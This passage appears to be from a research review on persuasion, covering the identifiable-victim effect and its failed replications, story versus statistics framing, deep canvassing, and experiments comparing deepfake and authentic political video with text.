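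In related experiments, the preference for one child largely disappeared when people could give to the child, the group or both. They gave similar amounts to each, and less overall than people who saw only one of the requests. As with the combined appeal for Rokia, comparison seemed to reduce generosity.

A later meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?*, pooled 95 samples with 13,259 participants and found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows, a pattern researchers call compassion fade. Compassion fade differs from the identifiable-victim effect, since one anonymous child and eight anonymous children differ in number but not in whether they are identified.

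### The pooled effect shrinks

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons, Lee and Feeley found that people helped identified victims more than unidentified ones. The average size of this identifiable-victim effect was r = 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.10), about an eighth of the effect in the first Rokia experiment.

The average combines very different tests and includes, for example, participants who no longer showed the effect because Small and colleagues had taught them about it. The effect was larger than average when the identified victim was a single person (0.10), when there was a photograph (0.07), and when people gave real money (0.08). Groups of identified victims did slightly worse than unidentified ones (−0.09). The conditions that seemed to help were those of the Rokia letter, which had a photograph of one child who was in poverty and not to blame for it.

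Lee and Feeley saw no serious lopsidedness in their funnel plot and had little concern about publication bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed the same studies in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, using robust Bayesian meta-analysis. This method fits many statistical models, some with publication bias and some without, and averages their results, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. They found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the average effect fell to r = 0.002. On their assumptions, the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

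*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, an essay on the statistics blog Replication Index, disputes that this method can show an effect to be absent. It argues that the method can pull an estimate towards zero twice. The models that allow for an effect assume in advance that small effects are more likely, and their estimates are then averaged with those of models in which the effect is exactly zero. A result of 0.002 therefore doesn't prove that the true average is that small.

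A simpler reason to doubt the published average is that the three most statistically powerful studies in Lee and Feeley's set all found effects of almost zero. One of them had 12,802 participants and found an effect of r = 0.004. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.02, which excludes the published average of 0.05.

The original experiments were far too small to detect an effect of r = 0.05. In the first Rokia experiment, an effect of that size would be a difference in donations of only about 20 cents, but with about 30 people in each group, a difference had to reach about $1 to be statistically significant.

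### Two failed replications

Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia research in a preregistered experiment and found no advantage for the identified victim. FORRT's public database of replications lists the result as a failed replication of *Sympathy and callousness*, with a partial eta squared of .000 (95% confidence interval .000 to .003). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in gifts that the type of appeal explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors the researchers varied. In the first Rokia experiment it was .06.

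The upper limit of .003 corresponds to an r of about 0.055. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but Lee and Feeley's r of 0.05 lies just inside the interval.

Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment, also with a preregistered design. Online, 2,003 Americans completed it, and 1,835 remained after exclusions. They read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and stated how much of a hypothetical $5 they would give. They did not give more to the single identified child than to a single unidentified child or to the group. FORRT's entry on *The "identified victim" effect* lists this replication as a failure too.

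The average answer was already about $3, and many people offered the full $5, so the scale left limited room for an especially moving child to attract more. Kogut and Ritov had let people name any amount. The scale could still pick up some differences, since participants offered less when the children had Russian names and nationality than when they were American (d = −0.24).

People also offered about as much for one child as for eight, even though the same $500,000 would save all eight. Donors may ignore the number of victims without preferring a named one.

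### Does real money rescue the effect?

There are good reasons to hesitate before rejecting the original finding. Maier and colleagues called their experiment a "far" replication, meaning it differed from the original in important ways. Participants made hypothetical donations online, while Small and colleagues gave people real dollar bills.

That difference could matter. OConnor, Lee and colleagues (2022) warn that moral psychology relies too heavily on online studies and self-reports, and that hypothetical choices, including those about donations, often fail to predict real behaviour. People can easily be generous when the money is imaginary, so Rokia's story may have little room to increase what they give. In Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, the average effect was reliably above zero only in studies that measured real donations.

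This defence works less well for the second replication, because Kogut and Ritov's own experiment used hypothetical money and still found the effect.

Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023) also tested the effect with real donations, in two online experiments with 3,671 participants in total. Their paper, *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, is a registered report, which means the journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. Participants chose between an option that paid them more and one that did more for a real child in need, through the charity Children International.

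The first experiment used Small and Loewenstein's method, telling participants either that a draw had already picked the child or that it would do so later. In the second, everyone's choice affected one child, and some participants also saw the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph. When people knew how their choice would affect the child, neither a child already chosen nor an identified one received more. Comparing single children should have made an effect easier to detect, since Lee and Feeley had found larger effects when the comparison was with a single unidentified victim (r = 0.13) than with a group. But a choice between two options may miss an effect on the size of gifts, which is what Small and Loewenstein found in the laboratory.

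Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) tested fundraising letters on 25,797 of a charity's past donors in a field experiment, reported in *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*. The letter about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than the letter about a statistical victim. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis includes this experiment, so it isn't separate evidence against their average. Past donors may also be unusual, because they already know and support the cause, and some throw letters away unopened.

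The charity Freedom from Hunger tested something closer to the combined appeal. All its letters told the story of one beneficiary, and some added scientific evidence that the programme worked. On average, adding the evidence changed neither the number of donors nor the size of their gifts. Among recent donors, it made those who had previously given large amounts more likely to give and those who had given small amounts less likely. The test shows that analytical content need not reduce donations overall. It doesn't contradict the Rokia result, because evidence that a programme works is a different kind of information from the number of people who are hungry.

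The Habitat for Humanity experiment and the original experiments with Rokia's appeal support the effect. All of them counted real gifts, and Rokia's appeal did better in both experiments that compared the two ordinary appeals. In all of them, a researcher handed people $5 and immediately offered them an envelope, an unusual procedure that none of the failed tests described here repeated. The effect could exist in that setting, where people have just received unexpected money and a stranger is standing nearby. A large preregistered experiment with the original letters and real dollar bills would settle whether it does.

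Even if naming one child in an appeal did increase giving, the effect would be much narrower than fundraisers usually assume. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues reviewed replications of research on giving. They list the identifiable-victim effect among the claims that failed in field experiments and a registered report. Asking people directly and matching their gifts did hold up. So did "unit asking", which prompts donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help. A single child may therefore still be useful in an appeal to help donors decide how much to give.

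### What the effect would be worth

Suppose a charity appeals to 10,000 people who each have $5 in hand, like the participants in Small and colleagues' study. The statistical appeal raises $1.17 per person, or $11,700 in total, and the standard deviation of gifts is $2. The table shows how much more an appeal for one child would raise under each estimate.

| Estimate of the effect | Extra per person | Extra in total | Increase |
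|---|---|---|---|
| First Rokia experiment | $1.66 | $16,600 | 142% |
| Pooled, single identified victim (r = 0.10) | $0.40 | $4,000 | 34% |
| Pooled, all comparisons (r = 0.05) | $0.20 | $2,000 | 17% |
| Reanalysis for publication bias (r = 0.002) | $0.01 | $80 | 1% |

If the pooled average effect were real, it would be well worth using, because changing the letter costs almost nothing. An r of 0.05 sounds negligible mainly because it measures the appeal's effect against all the other reasons gifts differ.

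If 5% of the 10,000 people who receive a mailing each give $40, the charity raises $20,000. Because most people give nothing, the standard deviation is nearly $9, and an r of 0.05 would add about 87 cents per letter, or about $8,700 in total, a 44% increase. Few fundraisers would expect that from a change of wording, and a mailing the size of Lesner and Rasmussen's should easily reveal it. The pooled average is therefore hard to believe for direct mail, even if it holds in other settings.

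To have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.05, a charity would have to approach about 3,100 people.

### Giving is not the same as agreeing

These experiments measure donations, which can also be used to test AI persuasion, since chatbots have tried to raise money for Save the Children too. But donations show little about what people believe. Small and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the famine was real, and both letters came from a charity that most readers had no reason to doubt.

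A gift is also weak evidence of the donor's views on policy. Someone can give Rokia three dollars and still oppose government spending on foreign aid. Nearly everyone already thinks that a hungry child should eat, so people who donate are acting on a view they already hold. A political message often has to change the views of people who have counterarguments.

For the same reason, the failed replications don't show that stories about individuals leave political opinions unchanged. Jenni and Loewenstein's airport experiment came closest to testing this. Participants read a news report about someone trapped in a car park after an earthquake, then rated how strongly they would support closing a nearby freeway because its vibrations might bring down more rubble. Closing it would add an hour and a half to the average commute. Some participants read only about "a man" or "a woman", while others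 also learned the victim's age, job and family situation, with or without a photograph. Support for closing the freeway was slightly higher among people who knew nothing about the victim, but with only 114 answers the difference could easily be due to chance.

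## Individual stories and opinions on policy

A journalist reporting on unemployment can follow one welder who lost her job, or explain how many factories in the region have closed and why. Political scientists call the first approach episodic framing and the second thematic framing. Springer and Harwood (2023) describe thematic news as in-depth background that tends to use statistics, and episodic news as coverage of individual instances or specific events, often one person's story. They add that people find episodic news more engaging.

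Engagement doesn't determine what people want the government to do. A viewer can feel sorry for the welder and still think she is responsible for finding work herself.

### Who gets the blame

In experiments for his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people television news that covered an issue through one frame or the other, then asked who was responsible for the problem. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), he concluded that episodic coverage leads viewers to blame private individuals, rather than government, for national problems such as poverty and terrorism. He argued that this coverage hides the connection between these problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

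The crossing-guard example shows how this could happen. Readers of a report about Maya may ask whether the driver was looking at his phone, or why a seven-year-old was walking to school alone. A report that vans have hit 11 children at unguarded crossings since 2020 gives readers no single driver or parent to blame, so they are more likely to ask what the town should have done.

The two kinds of report also differ in content. Thematic news often names social causes, such as factory closures, and viewers who then blame those causes may only be repeating what they have just heard. Blame is also different from an opinion on policy, because someone can think a poor family made bad choices and still want the state to feed the children.

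### Sympathy for a prisoner

*Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008), by the political scientist Kimberly Gross, measured opinion on a policy directly. Participants read a newspaper column arguing against mandatory minimum sentences, which stop judges from giving shorter terms. Some read a thematic version, and others read one of two episodic versions about a woman who received a harsh sentence under the policy.

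The episodic versions aroused more emotion, and readers who felt more sympathy and pity for the woman were more opposed to mandatory minimums. But when Gross controlled for these emotions, the thematic version was more persuasive.

Her analysis splits the effect of the story into two parts:

total effect = a × b + c′

Here, a is how much more sympathy the story arouses than the thematic version, b is how much opposition to the policy rises with each point of sympathy, and c′ is the story's remaining effect on opinion. Suppose the story adds 20 points of sympathy, and each point goes with 0.2 points more opposition. Sympathy then adds 4 points of opposition. If the story also makes a weaker case, and this lowers opposition by 6 points, the story produces 2 points less opposition overall than the thematic version, even though it arouses more sympathy.

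These numbers are invented. Gross found that c′ favoured the thematic version, which doesn't by itself mean that the story did worse overall. The estimate of b is also open to bias, because Gross randomly assigned the columns but not the sympathy. Readers who already disliked mandatory minimums may have felt sorrier for the woman. If so, the analysis would overestimate how much sympathy persuaded readers and make the rest of the story look worse than it was.

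Even so, one case could make a weaker argument against a law. Readers may decide that the woman's sentence was a rare mistake that a pardon could correct without changing the law, or they may disapprove of what she did. An argument about thousands of prisoners is harder to dismiss for either reason.

### Stories against statistics

Many more experiments have compared narratives with statistics as evidence for the same claim. An early meta-analysis by Allen and Preiss (1997) covered 15 studies and found statistics more persuasive than narratives. The effect was r = 0.10, or about 5 points on the 0–100 scale used earlier.

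That lead has not held up well. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reanalysed the same experiments and put the advantage of statistics at r = 0.04, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The prediction interval is very wide, so the result of a new comparison could plausibly fall anywhere from a 21-point advantage for statistics to a 16-point disadvantage. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2023) combined 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found almost no difference (r = 0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.045). With that many people, an average gap of more than 2 or 3 points in either direction is unlikely.

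An average near zero can hide opposite effects on different outcomes. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (Zebregs et al., 2015) found that in health campaigns, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. Zebregs and colleagues argue that this is because beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, depend mostly on reasoning, while intentions, like narratives, are closer to feelings.

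Newer work matches earlier findings on intentions but not on beliefs. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narratives increased both people's intentions to act and their perception of environmental risk, which is a kind of belief. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and had a larger effect when they described the local area.

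The influence of anecdotes also depends on the subject. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, reviewed 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when the issue involved a severe threat, health or the reader's own life. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, or when the issue was unrelated to health or affected other people. Xu's results partly agree, since narratives had an advantage in health messages that promoted prevention.

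For opinions on policy, these patterns slightly favour statistics. Support for a policy is an attitude, and many policies mostly affect other people. Health studies usually measure intentions about the participant's own behaviour, such as going for a screening test, and a story that gets someone to book a test may not change their views on health spending. Policies on crime, war or epidemics are a likely exception, because people may think they face a severe threat themselves.

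### Why stories can look so powerful

The finding that stories change minds gives a different impression on its own, because much of the research behind it compares a story with no message at all. Braddock and Dillard (2016) made this comparison in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* and found effects of r = 0.17 on beliefs and r = 0.19 on attitudes, or 9 to 10 points. Shen, Sheer and Li pooled 25 studies of health narratives and found an overall effect of only r = 0.063, or about 3 points. Audio and video narratives had a significant effect, but printed ones did not.

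*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) makes both comparisons in one meta-analysis of films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants in 77 experimental comparisons. It reports effects in standard deviations of the control group, so they can be interpreted much like d.

| Outcome | Story against no message or an unrelated one | Story against a non-narrative message with equivalent content (95% confidence interval) |
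|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32 | 0.01 (−0.32 to 0.34) |
| Attitudes | 0.28 | 0.44 (−0.54 to 1.43) |
| Intentions | 0.30 | 0.11 (−0.25 to 0.47) |
| Behaviour | 0.21 | 0.14 (−0.16 to 0.44) |

The middle column shows that stories work. Only 14 comparisons tested whether they work better than other messages, so the estimates in the last column are too uncertain to tell. The estimate for attitudes in that column is hard to believe because it is larger than the effect of stories compared with no message, and its interval is so wide that almost any answer is possible.

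Stories may persuade less outside the laboratory. Their average effect compared with no message was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but 0.11 in field experiments, where it was not clearly above zero. But people in several of the studies enjoyed the narrative version more than the factual one, and none of the head-to-head comparisons let them choose whether to watch. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be the audience they attract. A drama that persuades each viewer no better than a lecture could still change more minds if ten times as many people watch it.

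### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

The photograph of Alan Kurdi, the three-year-old Syrian boy whose body washed up on a Turkish beach on 2 September 2015, quickly reached a vast number of people. The psychologist Paul Slovic told the radio station WFDD that he and his colleagues measured the response by tracking Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", a common spelling of the boy's name. Searches rose sharply within days, then fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level.

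They also obtained records from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees, which had opened almost a month before the photograph appeared.

| Period | Average gifts per day (Swedish kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

Daily gifts fell by almost four-fifths between the first week and the second. By the sixth week, they were no longer significantly higher than before the photograph. Monthly giving lasted longer. The number of new monthly donors rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few had cancelled by January.

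Slovic and his colleagues contrast this response with the indifference to the Syrian death toll, which had reached about 250,000 by then. But as in the Baby Jessica case, attention may explain much of the difference, because the death toll was not on front pages around the world on the same day.

The best evidence on policy opinions comes from Portugal, where European Social Survey interviews happened to take place both before and after the boy's death. In *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?*, Heizler and Israeli (2024) compared 231 people interviewed between 10 June and the end of August with 251 interviewed between 3 September and 5 October.

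Opposition to admitting immigrants was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the later group, or about 6 points on the 0–100 scale. Heizler and Israeli equate this with the effect of about seven more years of education. People in the later group were also less reluctant to have an immigrant of another race or ethnicity as a boss or relative by marriage. But they were no less likely to think that immigrants take jobs, worsen crime or harm the economy. Their views on which skills immigrants should have did not change significantly either, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest change.

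So people became more willing to admit immigrants without coming to think that immigration was less harmful. If sympathy caused the change, the beliefs that people usually give as reasons for opposing immigration would still be there once the sympathy faded.

The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and another event that September could have caused the difference. Heizler and Israeli ran two placebo tests. Answers to a question about gay rights did not change after the boy's death, and attitudes to immigration did not change around a date in June when nothing notable happened. Both results are reassuring, but the main estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 11 points. Interviewers reached only about 40 people in the first half of September, so most of the later group answered at least two weeks after the photograph appeared. Any effect on opinion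 therefore did not vanish within days.

Heizler and Israeli also describe an earlier study that showed people the photograph at different times. In September, seeing it increased support for a more liberal refugee policy. By October, people's reactions depended on whether they were on the left or the right. Nearly all the participants had already seen the picture, so the study measured the effect of being reminded of it rather than seeing it for the first time. *Visual Portrayals of People in Need*, which used 25 news images of Syrian refugees and more than 4,500 respondents in Sweden, the United States and Britain, likewise found that ideology strongly affected how people responded. An emotional image may briefly unite people who disagree about policy, but they can soon interpret it according to the views they already held.

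### Stories on the doorstep

The strongest evidence that stories persuade comes from experiments on conversations. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three preregistered field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In this method, often called deep canvassing, canvassers listen without judging, tell a story about a relevant personal experience and invite the voter to tell one too.

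In the first experiment, some voters had a conversation about immigration that used only arguments, while others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy opinions. With the stories, voters became more favourable to immigrants by d = 0.08, or about 2 points, and the change lasted at least four months.

The other two experiments, about transgender people, had effects of 0.08 and 0.04. In one version, canvassers shared only other people's stories, on video. In the last experiment, canvassers talked to people by phone.

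Kalla and Broockman give two reasons why stories might succeed where arguments fail. People don't like to admit they were wrong, and they resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. They can answer a claim such as "immigrants are a small share of the population" by saying that immigrants still compete for jobs, but it is harder to argue with someone's account of what happened to them.

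A 2-point effect is small, but a change that lasts four months is rare for attitudes this firmly held. The experiment also compared stories with arguments on a real political question, outside a laboratory. It is less useful as evidence about emotion, because the added part of the conversation included a canvasser's attention and respect as well as a story, and many voters talked about their own lives. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiments cannot isolate one mechanism.

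In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tried to separate the effects of three strategies that earlier campaigns had used together, including asking voters to recall a similar experience of their own. Their evidence supports "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the group in question. This suggests that the story itself contributes to the campaigns' effect, though voters who hear it also learn facts about lives they may know little about.

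### A story about measles

Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective messages in vaccine promotion*, tested the kind of material that health agencies expect to work. In 2011 they surveyed 1,759 American parents and randomly assigned them to one of five groups:

- a correction of the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism
- a plain description of the dangers of the three diseases
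- photographs of children who had the diseases
- a dramatic story about a baby who almost died of measles
- for the control group, a text about feeding birds.

None of the four messages tested in *Effective messages in vaccine promotion* increased parents' intention to vaccinate a future child. According to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a story made parents more worried about serious side effects of the vaccine, and photographs increased belief that the vaccine causes autism. A correction reduced that false belief but also reduced the intention to vaccinate among parents who disliked vaccines most.

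Kisielius and Sternthal's theory offers one explanation for the backfiring. A picture of a sick child may remind a parent of whatever they have heard about sick children and vaccines, including rumours about autism. This is speculation, and when researchers test four messages on several outcomes, a few differences will appear by chance. It is more certain that the messages failed to increase parents' intentions to vaccinate, but this doesn't show that facts persuade better than stories, because the plain description failed too. Parents who already planned to vaccinate also couldn't increase their intentions much.

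The canvassing and vaccine experiments do not contradict each other. Canvassers told their stories in conversation with voters, and the experiment measured the voters' views about a group of people. Parents read the measles story alone on a screen and answered questions about a medical decision for their own child. These differences could matter more than how moving either story was, so it is risky to use either experiment to predict how a story will affect people in another setting, such as a conversation with a chatbot.

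### What a story contains besides emotion

When a story persuades better than statistics, emotion may not be the reason. Like the vivid Mill Road appeal, a story usually adds facts, and may also add an explanation and a source. Suppose Maya's mother speaks at a town meeting and support for the crossing guard rises. Her account of the green light suggests that a guard might have saved Maya and that a better signal would not have. She is also a witness with a stake in the matter. People may believe her because she lives beside the junction, or they may keep quiet about the cost because contradicting her would seem cruel.

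A story and a set of statistics therefore differ in their facts, explanation and source as well as in the feeling they arouse. Gross's experiment shows that asking participants how moved they were doesn't isolate the effect of emotion either, because people who already agree with a message may be more moved by it. Freling and colleagues' finding about emotional engagement has a similar limit. They sorted studies by subject, and a severe health threat differs from a mild non-health one in more than the emotion it arouses.

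A cleaner experiment would give every group the same facts about the accident and vary the emotional detail and the source separately. Half the participants would read the mother's account and half a police report. Within each half, some would also read about the sound of the brakes and the mother running from the kitchen. If those details raised support for the guard whoever told the story, emotion would be the likely reason. If they raised it only in the mother's account, the source would matter more.

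Such an experiment would need about 4,900 people for a single comparison between two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of the one in the immigration canvassing (d = 0.08).

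## Video, AI-generated video and deepfakes compared with text

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) gave people the same political message either as a short video or as a written transcript. The transcript reproduced every spoken word and described the important images, so the experiment changed the presentation while keeping the information nearly the same.

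### The same message as video and as transcript

The two preregistered experiments had 7,609 American participants in total. The first tested four of 48 political advertisements, on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage, on each of 4,266 people. The second tested three of 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 on each of 3,343 people. For every message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read the transcript or receive nothing.

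People who had watched or read a message then rated how sure they were that the event in it had happened. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they rated how sure they were that he had said this. Everyone, including people who had received no message, also rated how much they agreed with the message's claim. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

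| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened (video against transcript) | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message (video against transcript) | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it (video against transcript) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more (video against transcript) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the message (transcript against nothing) | 0.07 | 0.14 |

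On the 0–100 scale used earlier, video raised belief about 7 points more than the transcript did, but agreement only 2 to 3 points more. Across all 72 messages, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief, although the statistical model pulls the estimates for single messages towards the average.

"Minimal" is a fair description of video's 2- or 3-point advantage over the transcript, but the transcript's effect was just as small. Compared with receiving neither, watching the video changed agreement about twice as much as reading the transcript did. Wittenberg and colleagues conclude that as much as half of video's effect comes from something other than the information in it. They also point out that transcripts are dull to read, so a well-written article might narrow the gap.

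The belief question limits how widely the result applies, because learning that Sanders really called for free college doesn't give people a reason to agree with him. In the Mill Road example, the accident itself is a reason to hire a crossing guard, so a video that convinces more people it happened should also increase support for the guard. When an event is evidence for a policy, video's greater believability could affect opinion more than it did in these experiments.

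Wittenberg and colleagues are also cautious about attention. Their participants had to pass a test showing that they could watch and hear a clip, and they were shown the message directly. In a news feed, people may stop for a video and skip a paragraph, so video could reach a larger audience, as stories may. But a fabricated video may not attract one. Most of the deepfakes in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reached few people, although highly realistic ones drew more engagement.

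### AI-generated video in experiments

Researchers in international relations often describe an imaginary crisis in a few lines of text, then ask participants what their government should do. An AI-generated video might make the crisis feel more real. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment that compared four versions: an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated images, the long text alone, and a short text.

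The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest feelings and change policy preferences the most, but it did neither. Its effects were statistically indistinguishable from the plain long text's and marginally weaker than those of the text with images. All three long versions did better than the short text on every measure except attentiveness. The July 2026 version of the paper was titled *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, but by September the title referred to the "limits" of AI video instead.

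The amount of detail therefore seems to have mattered more than the medium, which fits the earlier point that vivid messages often persuade through the information they add. The result also does not necessarily conflict with the small advantage for video that Wittenberg and colleagues found, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per version.

Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which American voters watched either deepfake or authentic videos about a fictional policy. There was no statistically significant difference in how much the two changed opinions. Only 15% to 19% of participants correctly identified the deepfakes, and people who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better than those who were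 not familiar at all.

This result suggests that a campaign loses little by generating its footage. It doesn't show that either kind of video works better than text.

### Separating the false claim from the footage

Experts tend to see fake video as a greater threat than fake text. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from different formats on a seven-point scale. Video deepfakes averaged 6.19 and text 5.57, although the experts rated text as more threatening than video for health disinformation.

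As with vivid messages, testing whether the video itself adds danger requires a comparison group that reads the same claim. Suppose someone makes a deepfake of the Mill Road mayor saying that careless parents deserve no help from taxpayers. Her approval is 60% among people who see nothing, 52% among people who read the invented remark, and 51% among people who watch the deepfake. The deepfake lowers her approval by 9 points, but only 1 of those points comes from using video instead of text. If the comparison group had watched a genuine speech that raised her approval to 63%, the deepfake would appear to lower it by 12 points.

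Several experiments compare fake videos with a written version. Barari, Lucas and Munger presented 5,750 Americans with either fabricated videos of public officials or comparable misinformation as headlines or audio. According to *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, a summary of their 2025 article in the Journal of Politics, the videos deceived people, but no more than the other formats did. In *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, Hameleers (2024) also found that fake videos were no more credible than the same disinformation in text.

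These two results concern credibility. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an Irish experiment on voting intentions. Deepfakes made by an undergraduate reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians in them, but were not consistently more effective than the same false story in plain text.

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026, New Media & Society) reports a preregistered experiment in which 982 Americans read mock news articles containing false claims. One claim was that a missile had hit flight MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and the other was that Russia and Ukraine had reached a peace deal. The experiment compared articles that contained text alone, an AI-generated still image, or real video footage taken out of context.

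Format made no difference to credibility for the missing airliner. For Ukraine, people found the version with video more credible than the text and were more willing to engage with it, for example by sharing it. The most convincing format was therefore old footage with a false description, which requires no AI. Hameleers and van der Meer also asked about emotions, which did not differ by format for either subject. Fact-checks reduced credibility by about the same amount in every format.

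Because the claim stayed the same, this design can separate the effect of the format from the effect of the lie. The study measured whether people believed the articles and would engage with them, but not whether their opinions about the war changed. The AI versions had only still images, so the study also can't show the effect of AI-generated video.

### A deepfake, a cheapfake and a misleading caption

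Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared three kinds of deceptive video. Their experiment, published in Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly, had 802 Austrian participants. All of them saw a Facebook post with a video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, in one of four versions:

- an authentic clip about Christian values in Europe, with an accurate caption
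- a decontextualised video, which was the same clip with a false caption stating that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine
- a cheapfake, a video altered with simple editing, which combined the clip with audio from her other interviews under the same false caption
- a deepfake, in which she appeared to say that Christian refugees were particularly welcome, also under the false caption.

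For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded the invented words, and an app called Reface changed von der Leyen's lip movements to match.

The table shows how each deceptive version compared with the authentic one, as values of d.

| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her perceived integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False caption only | −0.26 | 0.23 | −0.12 |
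| Cheapfake | −0.31 | 0.44 | −0.18 |
| Deepfake | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

None of the differences in the first row is statistically significant. In the other two rows, all are significant except the cheapfake's effect on integrity.

Viewers found the deepfake the least credible version, yet they were more likely to believe the false claim and thought less of von der Leyen. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that a video can create a false belief even if viewers don't find it credible. They suggest that seeing and hearing her say the words leaves a memory that outlasts the initial doubt.

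The evidence that the fake footage caused this is weaker than it looks, because the deceptive posts differed from the authentic clip in two ways. They contained both a false claim and altered footage. A better test compares the deepfake with the real clip under the false caption, and these two did not differ significantly in their effects on false belief or integrity. Judging by the averages, the caption alone produced about three-quarters of the deepfake's effect on belief and half of the cheapfake's, though these shares are imprecise.

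The question about Christian refugees also closely matched the wording of the videos, so some participants may have reported what they had just heard. The posts had no significant effect on belief in broader false claims, such as the claim that refugees from Christian countries receive special benefits under EU rules.

### Damage to reputation over a week

In an early experiment, a University of Amsterdam team (2020) showed 287 people a short deepfake of a Dutch politician, and most found it credible despite its imperfect quality. Later audiences have often been more suspicious of deepfakes, but politicians' reputations still suffered.

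*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), by Hameleers, van der Meer, Tulin and Dobber, tracked this damage over time. Communication Research published it in March 2026, but the experiment dates from 2021. Petrova (2026) describes the design and results in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

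More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands watched either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigration. Participants answered questions at the start and again two and five days later.

Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician. Opponents' opinions changed little, mostly because their ratings were already very low. Viewers did not adopt the views expressed in the videos, and Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more favourable to the riot.

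Seeing the deepfake a second time further damaged the politician's reputation among Americans but did not make the video more believable. Most of the damage had faded in both countries by the end of the week. A fact-check shown to some participants immediately after the video further reduced their belief in the footage but did not repair the politician's reputation. A general warning about false news, shown before the video, had almost no effect.

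This design can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of the false claim, because the genuine and fake videos contained different words. A written report of the same remarks might have upset Pelosi's supporters just as much. The genuine address may also have improved some people's opinions of the politician, which would make the deepfake look more harmful than it was.

### Why doubt doesn't always protect a reputation

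One reason is that an average can hide a minority of believers. Suppose 25% of viewers believe an outrageous deepfake and lower their rating of the politician by 2 points on a seven-point scale, while the rest see through it and don't change theirs. The average rating falls by half a point, about the size of the deepfake's effect on von der Leyen's rating.

This arithmetic could also explain why a less believable fake sometimes does more harm. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found a plausible false statement more credible than an implausible one, but the implausible one damaged the politician's reputation more. For example, if half the audience believes a mild remark and deducts 1 point, the average loss is 0.5. If a quarter believes a shocking remark and deducts 3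 points, the average loss is 0.75. Both versions were deepfakes, so the difference in damage probably came from the words.

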